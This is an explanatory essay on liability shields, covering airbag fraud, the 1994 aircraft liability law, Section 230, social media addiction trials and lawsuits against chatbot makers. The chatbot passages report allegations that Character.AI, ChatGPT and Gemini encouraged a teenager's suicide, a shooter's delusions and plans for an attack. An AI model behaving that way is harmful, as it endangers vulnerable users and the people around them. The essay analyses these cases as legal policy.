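Most early airbag deaths happened when the device worked as designed, but some airbags sold by the Japanese supplier Takata exploded. Their inflators used ammonium nitrate, which can break down after years of heat and humidity and then burn too fast, bursting the metal casing and throwing fragments at the people in the car. These explosions have killed at least 28 people in the United States and injured hundreds more. Takata gave carmakers false test data for years and pleaded guilty to wire fraud in 2017. Carmakers had to recall about 67 million of its inflators.

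Frontal airbags saved 2,790 people in 2017, according to NHTSA's *Lives Saved in 2017 by Restraint Use and Minimum-Drinking-Age Laws* (2019), about a hundred times the number of Americans killed by Takata's defective inflators in all years combined. A law that shielded any type of device that saved more lives than it took would have protected Takata too, unless it made an exception for fraud. But other suppliers made inflators without the defect, and those would have protected people just as well.

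Takata had no immunity, but liability did not prevent these deaths. A company that expects to hide a defect may not worry much about damages, and one that goes bankrupt cannot pay them in full. Takata filed for bankruptcy in June 2017. Its plea agreement set aside $125 million for people its inflators had injured and $850 million for carmakers.

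## Did limiting lawsuits make small aircraft safer or more dangerous?

In 1994, Congress barred most lawsuits against makers of small aircraft over planes more than 18 years old. Accidents involving those planes then fell. The planes had been built long before, so the drop reflects how their owners behaved rather than safer design.

### The collapse of the market

General aviation covers all civilian flying except the airlines, from crop dusting to business jets. American manufacturers shipped about 18,000 general aviation aircraft in 1978 and 928 in 1994, according to GAO's *General Aviation* (2001). Shipments fell the most for piston planes, the small propeller planes that most private pilots fly. Beech and Cessna had shut down most of their single-engine piston production by the end of 1986, and Piper, the third big manufacturer, filed for bankruptcy in 1991.

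The manufacturers blamed lawsuits. A study for their trade association found that claims and legal defense cost the industry $24 million in 1976 and $210 million in 1986. Planes can fly for decades, and crash victims could sue over a plane of almost any age. *Tort Reform & GARA* (Rodriguez, 2005) reports that Cessna spent almost $25 million a year on lawsuits during eight years in which it built no piston planes. At least one suit concerned a 47-year-old plane.

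Many claims were weak. Beech reviewed 203 crashes that federal agencies had investigated and reported that none resulted from a design or manufacturing defect. It won most of the lawsuits but spent an average of $530,000 defending each claim. AOPA, the main association of private pilots, describes a $4.5 million suit against Cessna and its suppliers over a crash by a pilot who had five times the permitted blood alcohol level. The case settled for $50,000 after four years.

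Some of the legal expense resulted from the companies' own choices. Tarry and Truitt (1995) note in *Rhetoric and Reality* that manufacturers decided to fight nearly every case, whatever its merits. Admitting even a small defect could have reduced their sales.

The liability cost per plane also rose partly because sales had already fallen. The industry's total of $210 million comes to about $12,000 per plane if spread over 18,000 aircraft, but about $190,000 if spread over the roughly 1,100 shipped in 1988. The three big manufacturers put their own cost at $70,000 to $100,000 per plane in 1987, but the industry total also includes makers of engines and other parts. Higher prices drove away buyers, and each remaining buyer then had to cover more of the cost of lawsuits over old planes.

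Lawsuits were probably not the only cause of the industry's decline, although Cessna's chief executive called unlimited exposure to them the "sole reason" for closing its single-engine production lines. The experts GAO consulted also blamed recessions, the rising cost of fuel and maintenance, the repeal of a tax credit for business investment, and competition from other hobbies. Manufacturers had sold thousands of planes a year in the 1970s, so buyers had plenty of cheap used ones to choose from, and the new models offered few important improvements. Tarry and Truitt accept that lawsuits hurt the industry but warn against using small aircraft as a model for limiting liability elsewhere, because nobody had properly separated the effect of lawsuits from these other causes.

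### What the 1994 Act did

Congress responded with the *General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994*, a statute of repose. It bars lawsuits against an aircraft's manufacturer over accidents that happen more than 18 years after the aircraft was first delivered. It covers aircraft certified for fewer than 20 passengers, unless they were flying a scheduled passenger service at the time of the accident. A new part gets its own 18-year period, starting at installation.

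Suppose Cessna delivered a plane in 1976, a mechanic installed a new fuel pump in 1990, and the plane crashed in 1996. The pilot could not sue over the original wing but could sue the maker of the pump, because the 18-year period for suing over the pump ran until 2008. Under the same rule, each time a company replaced part of an AI model, a new 18-year period would begin for that part.

The Act has four exceptions. The time limit does not apply to:

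- people who were not aboard the aircraft, such as someone on the ground
- passengers traveling for emergency medical treatment
- claims under a written warranty that lasts longer than 18 years
- cases in which the manufacturer knowingly misled the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), or withheld required information from it, about something that contributed to the harm

A California appeals court relied on the last exception to let a lawsuit against Bell Helicopter go ahead. In 1998 a 22-year-old Bell helicopter crashed after part of its tail rotor failed, killing four people. Nine years earlier, Bell had asked the FAA to approve less frequent maintenance of that part, without mentioning at least five military helicopter crashes that investigators had linked to it. But *A Good Idea Stretched Too Far* (2008), a law review article, says that ambiguities elsewhere in the Act have caused victims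 much frustration.

The exceptions for bystanders and patients came out of a political bargain. Pilots were the people most likely to lose the right to sue, yet their association told Congress that 92% of them supported the bill because they hoped for cheaper planes and better technology. Bystanders and patients had not agreed to this bargain, so Congress preserved their right to sue. Congress also reasoned that FAA oversight would usually reveal a design defect within 18 years, since the agency approves each design, requires annual inspections and can ground every plane of a dangerous type.

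### How far production recovered

Lawsuits fell sharply after 1994. One large manufacturer told GAO it had about 80 open cases, down from about 900 in the early 1980s. Cessna started making single-engine piston planes again in 1996, and the industry's total shipments tripled to 2,816 in 2000. GAO's six experts, who included officials of the manufacturers' and pilots' associations, rated the Act the most important cause of the manufacturing recovery. They also credited a strong economy and schemes that let companies buy shares in a business jet. But the average price of a new piston plane rose 25% after inflation between 1994 and 1999, partly because manufacturers were selling more advanced models.

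The recovery then stalled. American factories shipped 2,316 airplanes in 2025, according to GAMA's *General Aviation Aircraft Shipment Report* (2026), fewer than in 2000 and about 13% of the 1978 figure. Only 1,290 were piston planes, compared with about 14,000 in 1978. In mid-2026, worldwide piston deliveries were about 3% below the previous year's, according to Australian Flying's *Piston aeroplane deliveries slump in Q2 2026* (2026).

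The Act probably helped save what was left of the industry. But if lawsuits over old planes had been the main cause of the collapse, ending them should have brought back more of the market. The Act may have come too late to bring back people who gave up flying in the 1980s, and manufacturers still faced 18 years of liability on every new plane.

### Helland and Tabarrok's study

General aviation's accident rate fell from 10.4 per 100,000 flight hours in 1982 to 7.1 in 1998. This does not show that the Act improved safety, because most of the decline came before 1994, while manufacturers were still fully liable. Flying also became safer for other reasons, including growth in corporate flying, where professional pilots have very few accidents.

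Helland and Tabarrok (2012), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, found a better way to isolate the Act's effect. Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care when somebody else will bear part of the loss. A pilot who can sue the manufacturer after a crash bears less of the loss than one who cannot, and the Act took away that right once a plane reached a set age.

In 1995, the owner of a plane built in 1976 could no longer sue over its original design, while the owner of the same model built in 1980 still could. Older planes may have more or fewer accidents anyway, so Helland and Tabarrok also compared planes over and under 18 years old before the Act. If older planes had fewer accidents relative to younger ones after 1994 than before, the loss of the right to sue is a likely explanation.

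In a 2008 working paper, Helland and Tabarrok matched the FAA's register of aircraft to federal accident records from 1982 to 2003. From more than 210,000 aircraft, they sampled 20,000, half of which had been in an accident, and weighted the results to represent the whole fleet. They also allowed for each plane's model, age, year of manufacture and permitted uses. A plane's chance of an accident in a given year was about 0.74%, and losing the right to sue reduced it by about 11%, or one fewer accident a year for every 1,200 planes. The published article's estimate is slightly larger, at 13.6%, according to *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard*, Tabarrok's summary on Marginal Revolution.

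Several checks in the working paper support the result. Planes that turned 18 after 1994 had a similar drop of about 12%. When Helland and Tabarrok pretended the Act had passed in 1987, the drop disappeared. A narrower comparison of planes aged 17 and 19 gave a drop of about 15%, but that estimate was too imprecise to rule out chance.

### Less flying and safer flying

Part of the drop in accidents came from people flying less. The study measures accidents per plane per year, so the rate can fall when planes fly less, even if flying is no safer. After the Act, the share of planes in active use fell by about 5% for models that had lost liability coverage. Night flying, which is more dangerous, fell by about two-thirds, but it was already uncommon, and the survey covered only two years after the Act. The evidence that total flying hours fell was weak.

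Owners also seem to have taken more precautions. This was hard to measure because the records cover only planes that had accidents, and careful pilots have fewer of them. Helland and Tabarrok therefore looked at accidents that the FAA blamed entirely on the weather, which should affect careful and careless pilots more equally. In those accidents, pilots of planes without liability coverage were more likely to have worn seat belts, filed a flight plan and had the plane inspected within the past year. Overall, they took about 10% more of the recorded precautions.

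It is less clear how many lives this saved. In the working paper, Helland and Tabarrok estimate that an 11% drop would mean about 150 fewer accidents and 58 fewer deaths a year. This assumes that fatal accidents fell as much as others, but they found a drop only in minor accidents, which made up 12% of the total. They put little weight on that breakdown because there were few accidents of each type. They also thought it plausible that only minor accidents fell, since pilots already have every reason to avoid a crash that could kill them. According to Marginal Revolution, the published version found that major accidents not involving mechanical failure fell too.

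The drop in flying also complicates the net-lives-saved argument, which depends on protection from lawsuits increasing a technology's use. Aircraft manufacturers sold more new planes after 1994, but owners who had lost the right to sue flew old ones less. If passengers avoided driverless taxis because they could not sue after a crash, and drove themselves instead, protecting developers from lawsuits could lead to more deaths.

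### Why the study does not test manufacturers' care

Manufacturers could not redesign a 1976 plane when it turned 18 in 1994, so the plane stayed the same while its owner's right to sue changed. This makes the study a strong test of owners' behavior, but it also means the study cannot test the third premise of the net-lives-saved argument, that manufacturers will stay careful once they are protected from lawsuits. Helland and Tabarrok's model predicts that weaker liability makes owners more careful but manufacturers less careful, with an uncertain effect on accidents overall.

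The Act probably did little to make manufacturers less careful when designing new planes, because they remain liable for a plane's first 18 years. A company that discounts future costs at 5% a year would value $1 million of damages 18 years away at about $415,000 today. The Act therefore removed the part of liability that matters least to a designer. Immunity from the first day of sale would remove all of that liability. Studies of immunity in medicine are more relevant to that case, because the doctors it protects are still treating patients.

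### Did liability keep older planes in the air?

Lawsuits can also reduce safety by making new products too expensive. *Strict Product Liability and Safety* (Nelson and Drews, 2008) estimated that rising liability costs reduced sales of new planes by 90% and left pilots flying older planes. It found that the fleet's greater age raised the accident rate by 25–35% between 1981 and 2000. High prices also led more people to buy homebuilt planes, which have more accidents and deaths.

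This supports the net-lives-saved argument better than Helland and Tabarrok's study does, because it concerns people who could not get a safer product. But the accident rate fell during most of those years, so Nelson and Drews must be claiming that it would have fallen faster with newer planes. Their estimate of the harm from liability also assumes that liability caused nearly all of the lost sales. If recessions, fuel prices and cheap used planes caused half of the drop in sales, lawsuits would be responsible for only part of the extra accidents.

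### Other shields in aviation

Airlines once had much stronger protection from lawsuits. The Warsaw Convention of 1929 limited what they owed for a passenger's death or injury on an international flight to about $8,300, unless they committed willful misconduct. In return, passengers did not have to prove negligence. Governments later raised the limit, and the Montreal Convention of 1999 abandoned it. Airlines now owe compensation for proven losses up to roughly $200,000 per passenger even if they were not at fault, and must pay any proven losses above that unless they show that they were not negligent or that someone else was solely to blame. Flying became far safer while this protection shrank, so legal protection for a young industry need not be permanent.

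After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress limited the airlines' liability for the attacks to the amount of their insurance. It also set up a fund that paid victims and their families about $7 billion. Those who accepted the money gave up most of their rights to sue, and about 97% of the families of the dead took part. Because the limit applied to attacks that had already happened, it could not have made the airlines less careful beforehand, but protecting AI developers from lawsuits over future accidents could make them less careful.

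Pilots also have limited protection from penalties when they report their own mistakes. Since the 1970s, they have been able to send confidential reports to NASA, which removes their names and shares the lessons. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the FAA will usually not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's license. Crimes, accidents and deliberate violations do not qualify, and injured people can still sue. A similar rule could encourage AI developers to report near misses without limiting victims' right to sue.

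### Which AI users have a pilot's control?

A private pilot must pass written and flight tests and log at least 40 hours in the air. The pilot decides whether to fly at night or in bad weather, and is usually among the first to die if the decision is wrong. Pilot error was involved in 80% of fatal general aviation accidents between 1994 and 1998, and mechanical failure in 13%. These are unusually good conditions for shifting responsibility from the manufacturer to the user. Helland and Tabarrok doubt that users of other products would respond the same way, because aviation is heavily regulated and pilots have plenty of safety information.

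Some professional users of AI have almost as much control over the risks as a pilot does. A programmer can test code from an AI agent before running it and limit which files the agent can change. A lawyer can check every case that a chatbot cites. Losing the right to sue the developer might make both more careful, although the lawyer's client might suffer most from a mistake. A driver supervising Autopilot has less control than a pilot, because the system can fail suddenly after hours of working well. A passenger in a driverless taxi and a patient whose doctor relies on a faulty AI diagnosis have almost no control.

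Under an AI law modeled on the 1994 Act, Joan Pike could still sue, because she was in a crosswalk, not in the taxi. So could Dillon Angulo and the family of Naibel Benavides Leon, since neither victim was in the Tesla. Megan Garcia's son was using the chatbot himself, though he was fourteen and had none of a pilot's training. The law could therefore block her claim, but only if the chatbot was more than 18 years old.

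## What did Section 230 do to platforms' care, and does it cover AI?

Supporters of a liability shield for chatbots often want one like Section 230, the 1996 federal law that protects internet platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post. It is much stronger than the aircraft law because it applies from a platform's first day and never expires. Congress passed it partly to make platforms more careful, after a court had penalized one for moderating.

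### The Prodigy ruling

In 1994 an anonymous user of Prodigy, an early online service, wrote on its "Money Talk" bulletin board that the brokerage firm Stratton Oakmont had committed "major criminal fraud" in a share offering. The firm sued Prodigy for libel and demanded $200 million.

The case depended on whether Prodigy was more like a newspaper or a bookshop. A newspaper is responsible for a libel it prints, but a bookshop is usually responsible only if it knew, or had reason to know, what was in the book. In 1991 a federal court had compared the online service CompuServe to a library, because it had little control over the publication at issue. Prodigy, which marketed itself to families, had more control. It scanned messages for offensive language and had "Board Leaders" who could delete messages that broke its rules.

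In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), a New York trial judge held that these efforts made Prodigy a publisher, like a newspaper. It did not matter that the efforts were far from comprehensive, as the lawyer Samson notes in a summary of the case. Prodigy's users posted 60,000 messages a day, which the company said was too many to review by hand. The judge dismissed the worry that other services would now stop moderating, reasoning that if families wanted a cleaner service, the market would compensate Prodigy for the extra liability.

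Stratton Oakmont dropped the suit that October, according to RCFP's *Broker drops suit against Prodigy over anonymous statements* (1995). Its founders later pleaded guilty to securities fraud.

### Two protections and few conditions

Congress responded to the ruling in February 1996 with a law, listed in the U.S. Code as *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*, that gives platforms two protections. First, courts may not treat a platform as the "publisher or speaker" of information somebody else provided. Second, a platform is not liable for removing, in good faith, material it considers obscene, violent, harassing or otherwise objectionable.

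*Zeran v. America Online* (1997) made the first protection far more important. Days after the Oklahoma City bombing in April 1995, someone posted advertisements on AOL for T-shirts joking about the attack. The ads told buyers to call Kenneth Zeran in Seattle, who had nothing to do with the shirts or the posts. He received death threats and, at one point, an abusive call about every two minutes. He complained to AOL repeatedly, but new ads kept appearing.

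Zeran argued that AOL, like a bookshop, should at least be liable for a libel it knew about. A federal appeals court held that Section 230 barred this liability too. The court reasoned that if a complaint were enough to make AOL liable, AOL would delete anything that anyone complained about and would avoid looking for problems itself. Other courts followed, so a platform could generally leave a harmful post online even after the victim had reported it.

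In Section 230's findings, Congress praised the internet as a forum for political discussion, culture and education. The statute's stated aims include a free market and better filtering tools for parents, but Congress did not pass it to save lives. To be protected, platforms don't have to meet any safety conditions comparable to vaccine licensing. Since 1998 they have had to tell customers that parental controls are commercially available, but the statute imposes almost no other duties. Congress also created no fund to compensate people like Zeran, who got nothing from AOL. Section 230 does leave federal criminal law and intellectual property law in force.

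### Did immunity make platforms more careful?

Suppose the users of a bulletin board post 100 libels a year, each causing $50,000 of harm. Screening would cost the owner $200,000 a year and catch 90 of them. The owner's costs would depend on the liability rule:

| Rule | Yearly cost with screening | Yearly cost without screening |
|---|---|---|
| Prodigy ruling | $700,000 | $0 |
| Section 230 | $200,000 | $0 |
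| Ordinary negligence | $200,000 | $4.5 million |

Under the Prodigy ruling, an owner who screens pays for the screening and for the ten libels it misses, while an owner who never screens is in CompuServe's position and owes nothing. Section 230 makes moderation cheaper by removing the $500,000 liability for those ten libels, but an owner who does nothing still pays nothing. A negligence rule would also have removed that liability, but it would have made an owner who didn't screen pay for the 90 libels that reasonable screening would have stopped.

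Section 230 therefore made care possible but didn't require it. Platforms moderate when users or advertisers want them to, and large platforms have often had strong commercial reasons to do so. A platform whose customers like abusive content has the same immunity but no commercial reason to remove that content.

Defenders of the law would object that the negligence row leaves out two harms. One is that platforms would delete true posts by mistake. A platform cannot easily tell whether an accusation of fraud is true, and it earns almost nothing from any single post, so deleting is the safe choice. Other users lose the information, but the platform does not bear that loss. Under a negligence rule, Prodigy would have had a strong reason to delete the warnings about Stratton Oakmont.

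The other is the cost of defending lawsuits, including those a careful platform would win. Cistulli, in *Generative AI Meets Section 230*, quotes an appeals court's warning about "death by ten thousand duck-bites" and argues that start-ups would suffer most. Writing for the digital rights group EFF, Cope (2026) predicts in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* that services will take down users' speech to avoid long lawsuits. This is a good argument for letting courts dismiss weak cases quickly, but a less convincing one for protecting a platform that ignores a serious and specific complaint.

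Matthew Herrick's case shows what such protection can allow. In 2016 a former boyfriend began impersonating him on the dating app Grindr and sending men to his home and workplace for sex. Herrick said that more than a thousand men responded, that he had complained to Grindr dozens of times, and that a rival app had dealt with the same problem quickly. He argued that Grindr was defectively designed because it could not keep an abusive user out. In 2019 a federal appeals court held that Section 230 barred the main claims, so Grindr never had to show that blocking the impersonator was difficult or expensive.

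It is hard to measure how common such cases are or how much moderation the law encouraged. Section 230 took effect nationwide at once, so researchers can't make a comparison like the one between planes just over and just under 18 years old. The best available tests come from later exceptions to the immunity.

### The exception for sex trafficking

In April 2018 Congress removed part of Section 230's immunity through a law known as FOSTA. Victims of sex trafficking can now sue a website if its conduct violated the federal trafficking statute, and states can prosecute websites for conduct that would violate that statute or amount to a new federal offense of promoting prostitution online. Congress said websites advertising prostitution had been "reckless" and had "done nothing to prevent" trafficking. It kept the protection for websites that remove material in good faith.

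Craigslist closed its personal advertisements in March 2018, before the bill was signed, and said it could not take the risk. Most of those advertisements were unrelated to trafficking, so the closure supports the prediction that platforms facing liability will also remove lawful speech.

There is much less evidence that FOSTA helped victims. GAO found in 2021 that federal prosecutors had brought only one case under the law's new aggravated offense for websites, and that no court had awarded damages under that provision. It also reported that sites had moved abroad, which made evidence harder to collect. The FBI had seized Backpage, the largest site for such advertisements, five days before FOSTA took effect. Section 230 didn't prevent this because it had never blocked enforcement of federal criminal law. The seizure makes it hard to tell which later changes FOSTA caused.

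Some sex workers say the law made them less safe, because online advertisements had let them screen clients and work indoors. In a 2020 survey by the sex workers' group Hacking//Hustling, about a third of online respondents reported more violence from clients. The sample was small and self-selected, so the survey cannot show how common this was.

A better-known study covers an earlier period, between 2002 and 2010, when Craigslist opened its "erotic services" section in different cities at different times. In a working paper titled *Craigslist's Effect on Violence Against Women*, the economists Scott Cunningham, Gregory DeAngelo and John Tripp compared killings of women in these cities before and after the section opened, and estimated that it reduced them by 10–17%. If so, a website that some traffickers used may have saved many lives on balance, and lawsuits that shut it down would have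 led to more deaths.

The size of the estimate is hard to believe. A 2006 study led by Devon Brewer estimated that prostitutes made up 2.7% of American women killed between 1982 and 2000. Even if Craigslist had prevented all killings of prostitutes, the number of women killed would have fallen by only about 3%. The rest of the estimated drop would have to come from fewer killings of other women, or from other differences between the cities. The listings may still have made some women safer, but the Craigslist study is weak support for a claim about net lives saved. It also does not measure FOSTA's effects, because Craigslist closed the section in 2010, before FOSTA, under pressure from state attorneys general.

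### Suing over a platform's design

Plaintiffs found a way around Section 230 by suing over a platform's design instead of its users' posts. In 2017 three young men died in Wisconsin when their car ran off the road at more than 100 mph. One of them had just opened Snapchat's speed filter, which displayed a user's speed on a photo or video. Their parents said that many users believed the app would reward them for passing 100 mph, and that Snap knew this.

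In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, let parents from two of the families sue. It held that the claim concerned Snap's duty to design a reasonably safe product, and that Snap could have met this duty without changing anything its users posted. The following month Snap said it would remove the filter, which it had offered since 2013 despite earlier crashes linked to it. The timing suggests the threat of liability mattered, though a single case proves little and Snap had faced public criticism for years.

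The distinction between design and content is less clear for features such as autoplay and infinite scroll. A notification at 2 a.m. can wake a child whatever its content, but an endless feed is compelling largely because of the posts in it. Public Knowledge's *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire* notes that the federal court handling many of the social media cases barred some claims about features because those features were part of publishing other people's content. The U.S. Supreme Court could have clarified the law in *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023), a case about recommendations of terrorist videos, but it decided the case without ruling on Section 230.

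### The addiction trials of 2026

Thousands of people, school districts and governments have sued Meta, YouTube, TikTok and Snap, arguing that the companies designed their platforms to addict children. On March 25, 2026, a day after a New Mexico jury found against Meta in a suit by that state, a Los Angeles jury reached the first verdict in an individual's case (Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026)). It found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded a young woman $6 million.

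Meta asked the judge to throw out the verdict, arguing that Section 230 barred the claim because the woman was addicted to other people's content, not to the platforms themselves (Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*). The judge refused in June (MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026)), and Meta appealed in July (ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame for social* (2026)).

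Most of the cases that followed ended without a verdict. The next two teenagers chosen for trial settled or dropped their claims, and the first school district settled with all the companies, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026). A second Los Angeles trial, of two teenagers' claims, began in late October. Meta settled with one just before the trial and with the other during jury selection. Snap, the only company left, settled with both on November 2, according to Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial testing claims social media caused* (2026).

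The states obtained much more money. New Mexico's total reached almost $950 million in August, when a judge ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a youth mental health fund on top of the jury's $375 million. Later that month, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle the claims of 47 states (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial over teen*). The settlement is about 8% of Meta's 2025 revenue.

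Meta also agreed to set a hard cap on children's daily use, stop push notifications during school hours, check users' ages more reliably and limit displays of "like" counts. None of these measures requires Meta to read a post before it appears. The company could have adopted them years ago, but agreed to them only after the states took it to trial. This is better evidence than the Snap case that liability can make a platform take more care, although nobody yet knows how much the changes will help children. The states sued under consumer protection and privacy laws, so the settlement is not direct evidence about injury suits.

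On August 10 the Ninth Circuit refused to stop about 2,400 federal addiction suits, but it did not decide whether Section 230 covers them. Stanciuc (2026), in *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered*, explains that the judges considered the appeal premature and will normally review such decisions only after a trial. The court reasoned that Section 230 is a defense to liability and does not give platforms a right to avoid being sued.

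Even a platform that eventually wins may therefore have to pay for a trial first. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) argues that the law's main value was getting bad cases dismissed as early as possible. Trial judges can still dismiss them early, but platforms in the western states can no longer appeal immediately when a judge wrongly refuses. Section 230 is still useful against claims over users' content. In August, Meta invoked it against a suit over fake investment advertisements that used real advisers' faces (Stanciuc, *Meta invokes Section 230 to kill fake-ad lawsuit*, 2026).

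### Is a chatbot's answer somebody else's information?

Section 230 protects a platform from liability only for information from "another information content provider." The statute defines such a provider as anyone responsible, "in whole or in part," for creating or developing the information. A company whose chatbot helps create a harmful answer may therefore count as a provider of that answer and lose the protection.

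Suppose someone asks how much of a painkiller is safe to take. Section 230 probably protects a search engine that displays a dangerous forum post, because the post's author wrote the advice. It probably doesn't protect a chatbot that composes its own dangerous recommendation, because no user or outside website wrote that answer. The hardest case is a chatbot that accurately summarizes the forum post, because it chooses the words but the dangerous advice came from someone else.

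Courts often ask whether a platform "materially contributed" to what made the content unlawful. In a 2008 case, a roommate-matching site lost protection for questions that required users to state their sex, sexual orientation and whether they had children, because the questions allegedly broke housing discrimination law. By that test, an AI's faithful summary has a better claim to protection than advice it invents.

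Developers can argue that a model only rearranges what people wrote in its training data and what the user typed. This argument has a little support in the statute, which covers providers of software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content." But a provider loses protection for anything its software helps to create. At the oral argument in *Gonzalez*, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated text goes beyond picking and digesting and would not be protected. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, the law's two main authors, have said the same, though their views don't bind a court. Public Knowledge also thinks Section 230 does not cover generative AI, but acknowledges that others disagree.

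This reading seems better for most conversations about suicide, in which the chatbot writes its own replies to one person. Section 230 would even more clearly give no defense to the owner of the driverless taxi that hit Joan Pike, because her claim isn't about anything a third party published.

### Garcia and the cases that followed

The best-known ruling on a chatbot's liability did not settle whether Section 230 covers AI. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the maker of Character.AI, over her son's suicide, and the company asked the court to dismiss the case. *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers* (Rinkerman, 2026) lists the company's core arguments, which did not include Section 230. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words, that product liability law does not apply to a service or to ideas, and that it had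 owed no legal duty.

In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of the federal court for the Middle District of Florida, let most of the case proceed. She accepted that courts do not usually treat ideas and words as products, which is why a federal court had rejected a product liability claim against the maker of the video game *Mortal Kombat*. But a Florida trial court had treated the ride-hailing app Lyft as a product when the alleged defect was in the app itself. Conway likewise let Garcia sue over defects in the design of Character.AI's app, but not over the ideas expressed in it. She also said she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech.

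Conway also let the claims against Google proceed. Garcia alleged that Google had supplied technology for Character.AI and helped integrate its models into the app, which could make Google liable in the same way as the maker of a defective part. If other courts agree, a company that supplies a model could be liable for another company's chatbot.

Because the ruling was preliminary, Conway had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, and Garcia still had to prove them. The parties announced a settlement on January 7, 2026, before trial, so no jury decided whether the app was defective and no appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning. Other judges may find the ruling persuasive but do not have to follow it.

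A newer Florida case may go further. Vandana Joshi sued OpenAI in May 2026 over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, in which her husband died. She alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman's delusions and helped him choose weapons and a time when the campus would be busy. In her complaint, she argues that Section 230 does not apply, because OpenAI helps create ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI has moved to dismiss the case, saying it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). Joshi has replied that the First Amendment does not protect the company either (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

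In June 2023 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to deny Section 230 immunity in any claim involving generative AI. *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Consumers and Deny AI Companies* (2023), from Senator Hawley's office, presents the bill as a way to avoid repeating Congress's mistakes with social media. The bill died when that Congress ended, and a 2024 proposal to let all of Section 230 expire also failed. Cistulli opposes broad exclusions for AI and would instead match a company's obligations to its size and the risk of its system.

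Meanwhile, families keep suing AI developers. Axios' *Judges may shape AI safety before Congress does* describes a father's claim that Google's Gemini chatbot encouraged his son to plan a mass-casualty attack and then kill himself. Google answered that Gemini had referred the son to a crisis hotline several times. In a negligence case, a jury could weigh those referrals against the rest of the conversation. If Section 230 applied, Google would not need to show that it had taken any care.

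## Would immunity make AI developers spend less on safety?

The argument for immunity based on net lives saved works only if companies stay careful once they have immunity. In theory, they will cut back on safety unless something other than lawsuits makes deaths expensive for them. The evidence, most of it from medicine, is more mixed, because fear of lawsuits leads to both useful and wasteful precautions.

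### The firm's calculation

The standard economic model assumes that a firm chooses its safety spending to keep its own costs as low as possible. If it spends x, the expected harm is h(x), which falls as x rises. The firm expects to pay a share λ (lambda) of that harm, so it chooses x to minimize

x + λ·h(x)

In Shavell's model of strict liability, λ, the share of the harm that the firm pays for, is 1. The firm also pays for prevention, so the choice that minimizes its own costs also minimizes society's. Full immunity would reduce λ to 0, but even without immunity it is usually below 1 in practice, because some victims never sue, some cannot prove their case and others settle for less than they lost.

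Suppose an AI product causes 10 deaths a year, and each death counts as a $10 million loss. A safeguard costing $20 million a year would prevent four of those deaths.

| Share of the harm the firm expects to pay (λ) | Yearly cost without the safeguard | Yearly cost with the safeguard | What the firm does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 million | $80 million | Installs it |
| 0.5 | $50 million | $50 million | Could go either way |
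| 0 | $0 | $20 million | Leaves it out |

The safeguard is worth having in every row, since it prevents $40 million of harm and costs $20 million. But the firm gains from it only if λ is above 0.5. The break-even point is the same under negligence if the firm would owe damages only for the four deaths it could have prevented.

The safeguard costs $5 million for each life it saves, so the firm will install it if each death would cost the firm more than $5 million in damages, fines and lost customers. If a $1 million fix saved the same four lives, the firm would install it if each death cost more than $250,000. Partial immunity therefore puts expensive safeguards at risk first, and firms may keep cheap ones even under full immunity if deaths hurt their business.

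If the product also prevents 100 deaths a year, it saves 90 lives on balance without the safeguard and 94 with it, so it passes a net-lives-saved test either way. A company whose immunity depended on that test would gain nothing by spending the $20 million. A legislature could instead make companies adopt every safeguard that is worth its cost, but negligence law already requires roughly that.

### What doctors did when patients could not sue

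The U.S. military health system is close to an experiment with λ at zero. Active-duty service members cannot sue for malpractice when military doctors treat them on a base. Their families can sue, and so can service members treated at civilian hospitals. Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, used these differences to estimate how immunity affects treatment.

They compared the care service members received on and off base. Care at military and civilian hospitals may differ for reasons other than the right to sue, so they subtracted the difference found among patients who could sue in both places. They also studied closures of base hospitals, which moved many service members to hospitals they could sue. The records covered nearly 12 million people between 2003 and 2013.

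Immunity for doctors reduced spending on hospital inpatients by about 5%, with no measurable harm to patients' health. Patients who could not sue had 22% less diagnostic testing, according to *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018), NBER's summary of the research. The health measures included deaths and hospital readmissions, but the researchers, Frakes and Gruber, did not consider them conclusive.

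This is the best evidence that people can remain careful enough without the threat of lawsuits. But doctors did cut back on precautions, and patients seem to have been no worse off because many of the tests had been of little use. AI developers know much less about which safety tests matter, so they could easily cut the wrong ones. Military doctors are also more likely than other doctors to earn a salary, so they may gain little by skipping a test, while a company that skips one keeps the money it would have spent.

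Evidence from childbirth is less reassuring. In *First Do No Harm?*, Currie and MacLeod (2006) examined births in states that changed their rules on lawsuits between 1989 and 2001. Caps on damages for pain and suffering increased cesarean sections by about 5% and preventable complications, such as excessive bleeding, by about 6%. The changes in the law had no effect on complications that doctors can't prevent, such as breech births, which suggests that doctors' behavior caused the increases. The changes also had no effect on newborns' scores on a standard health check.

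Currie and MacLeod attribute the extra operations to money and time. Doctors were paid about twice as much for a cesarean as for a normal delivery, and the operation can take less time. A doctor who worries less about a lawsuit may be more willing to operate in a borderline case. The estimate for caps depends on accounting for other reforms that states often passed at the same time.

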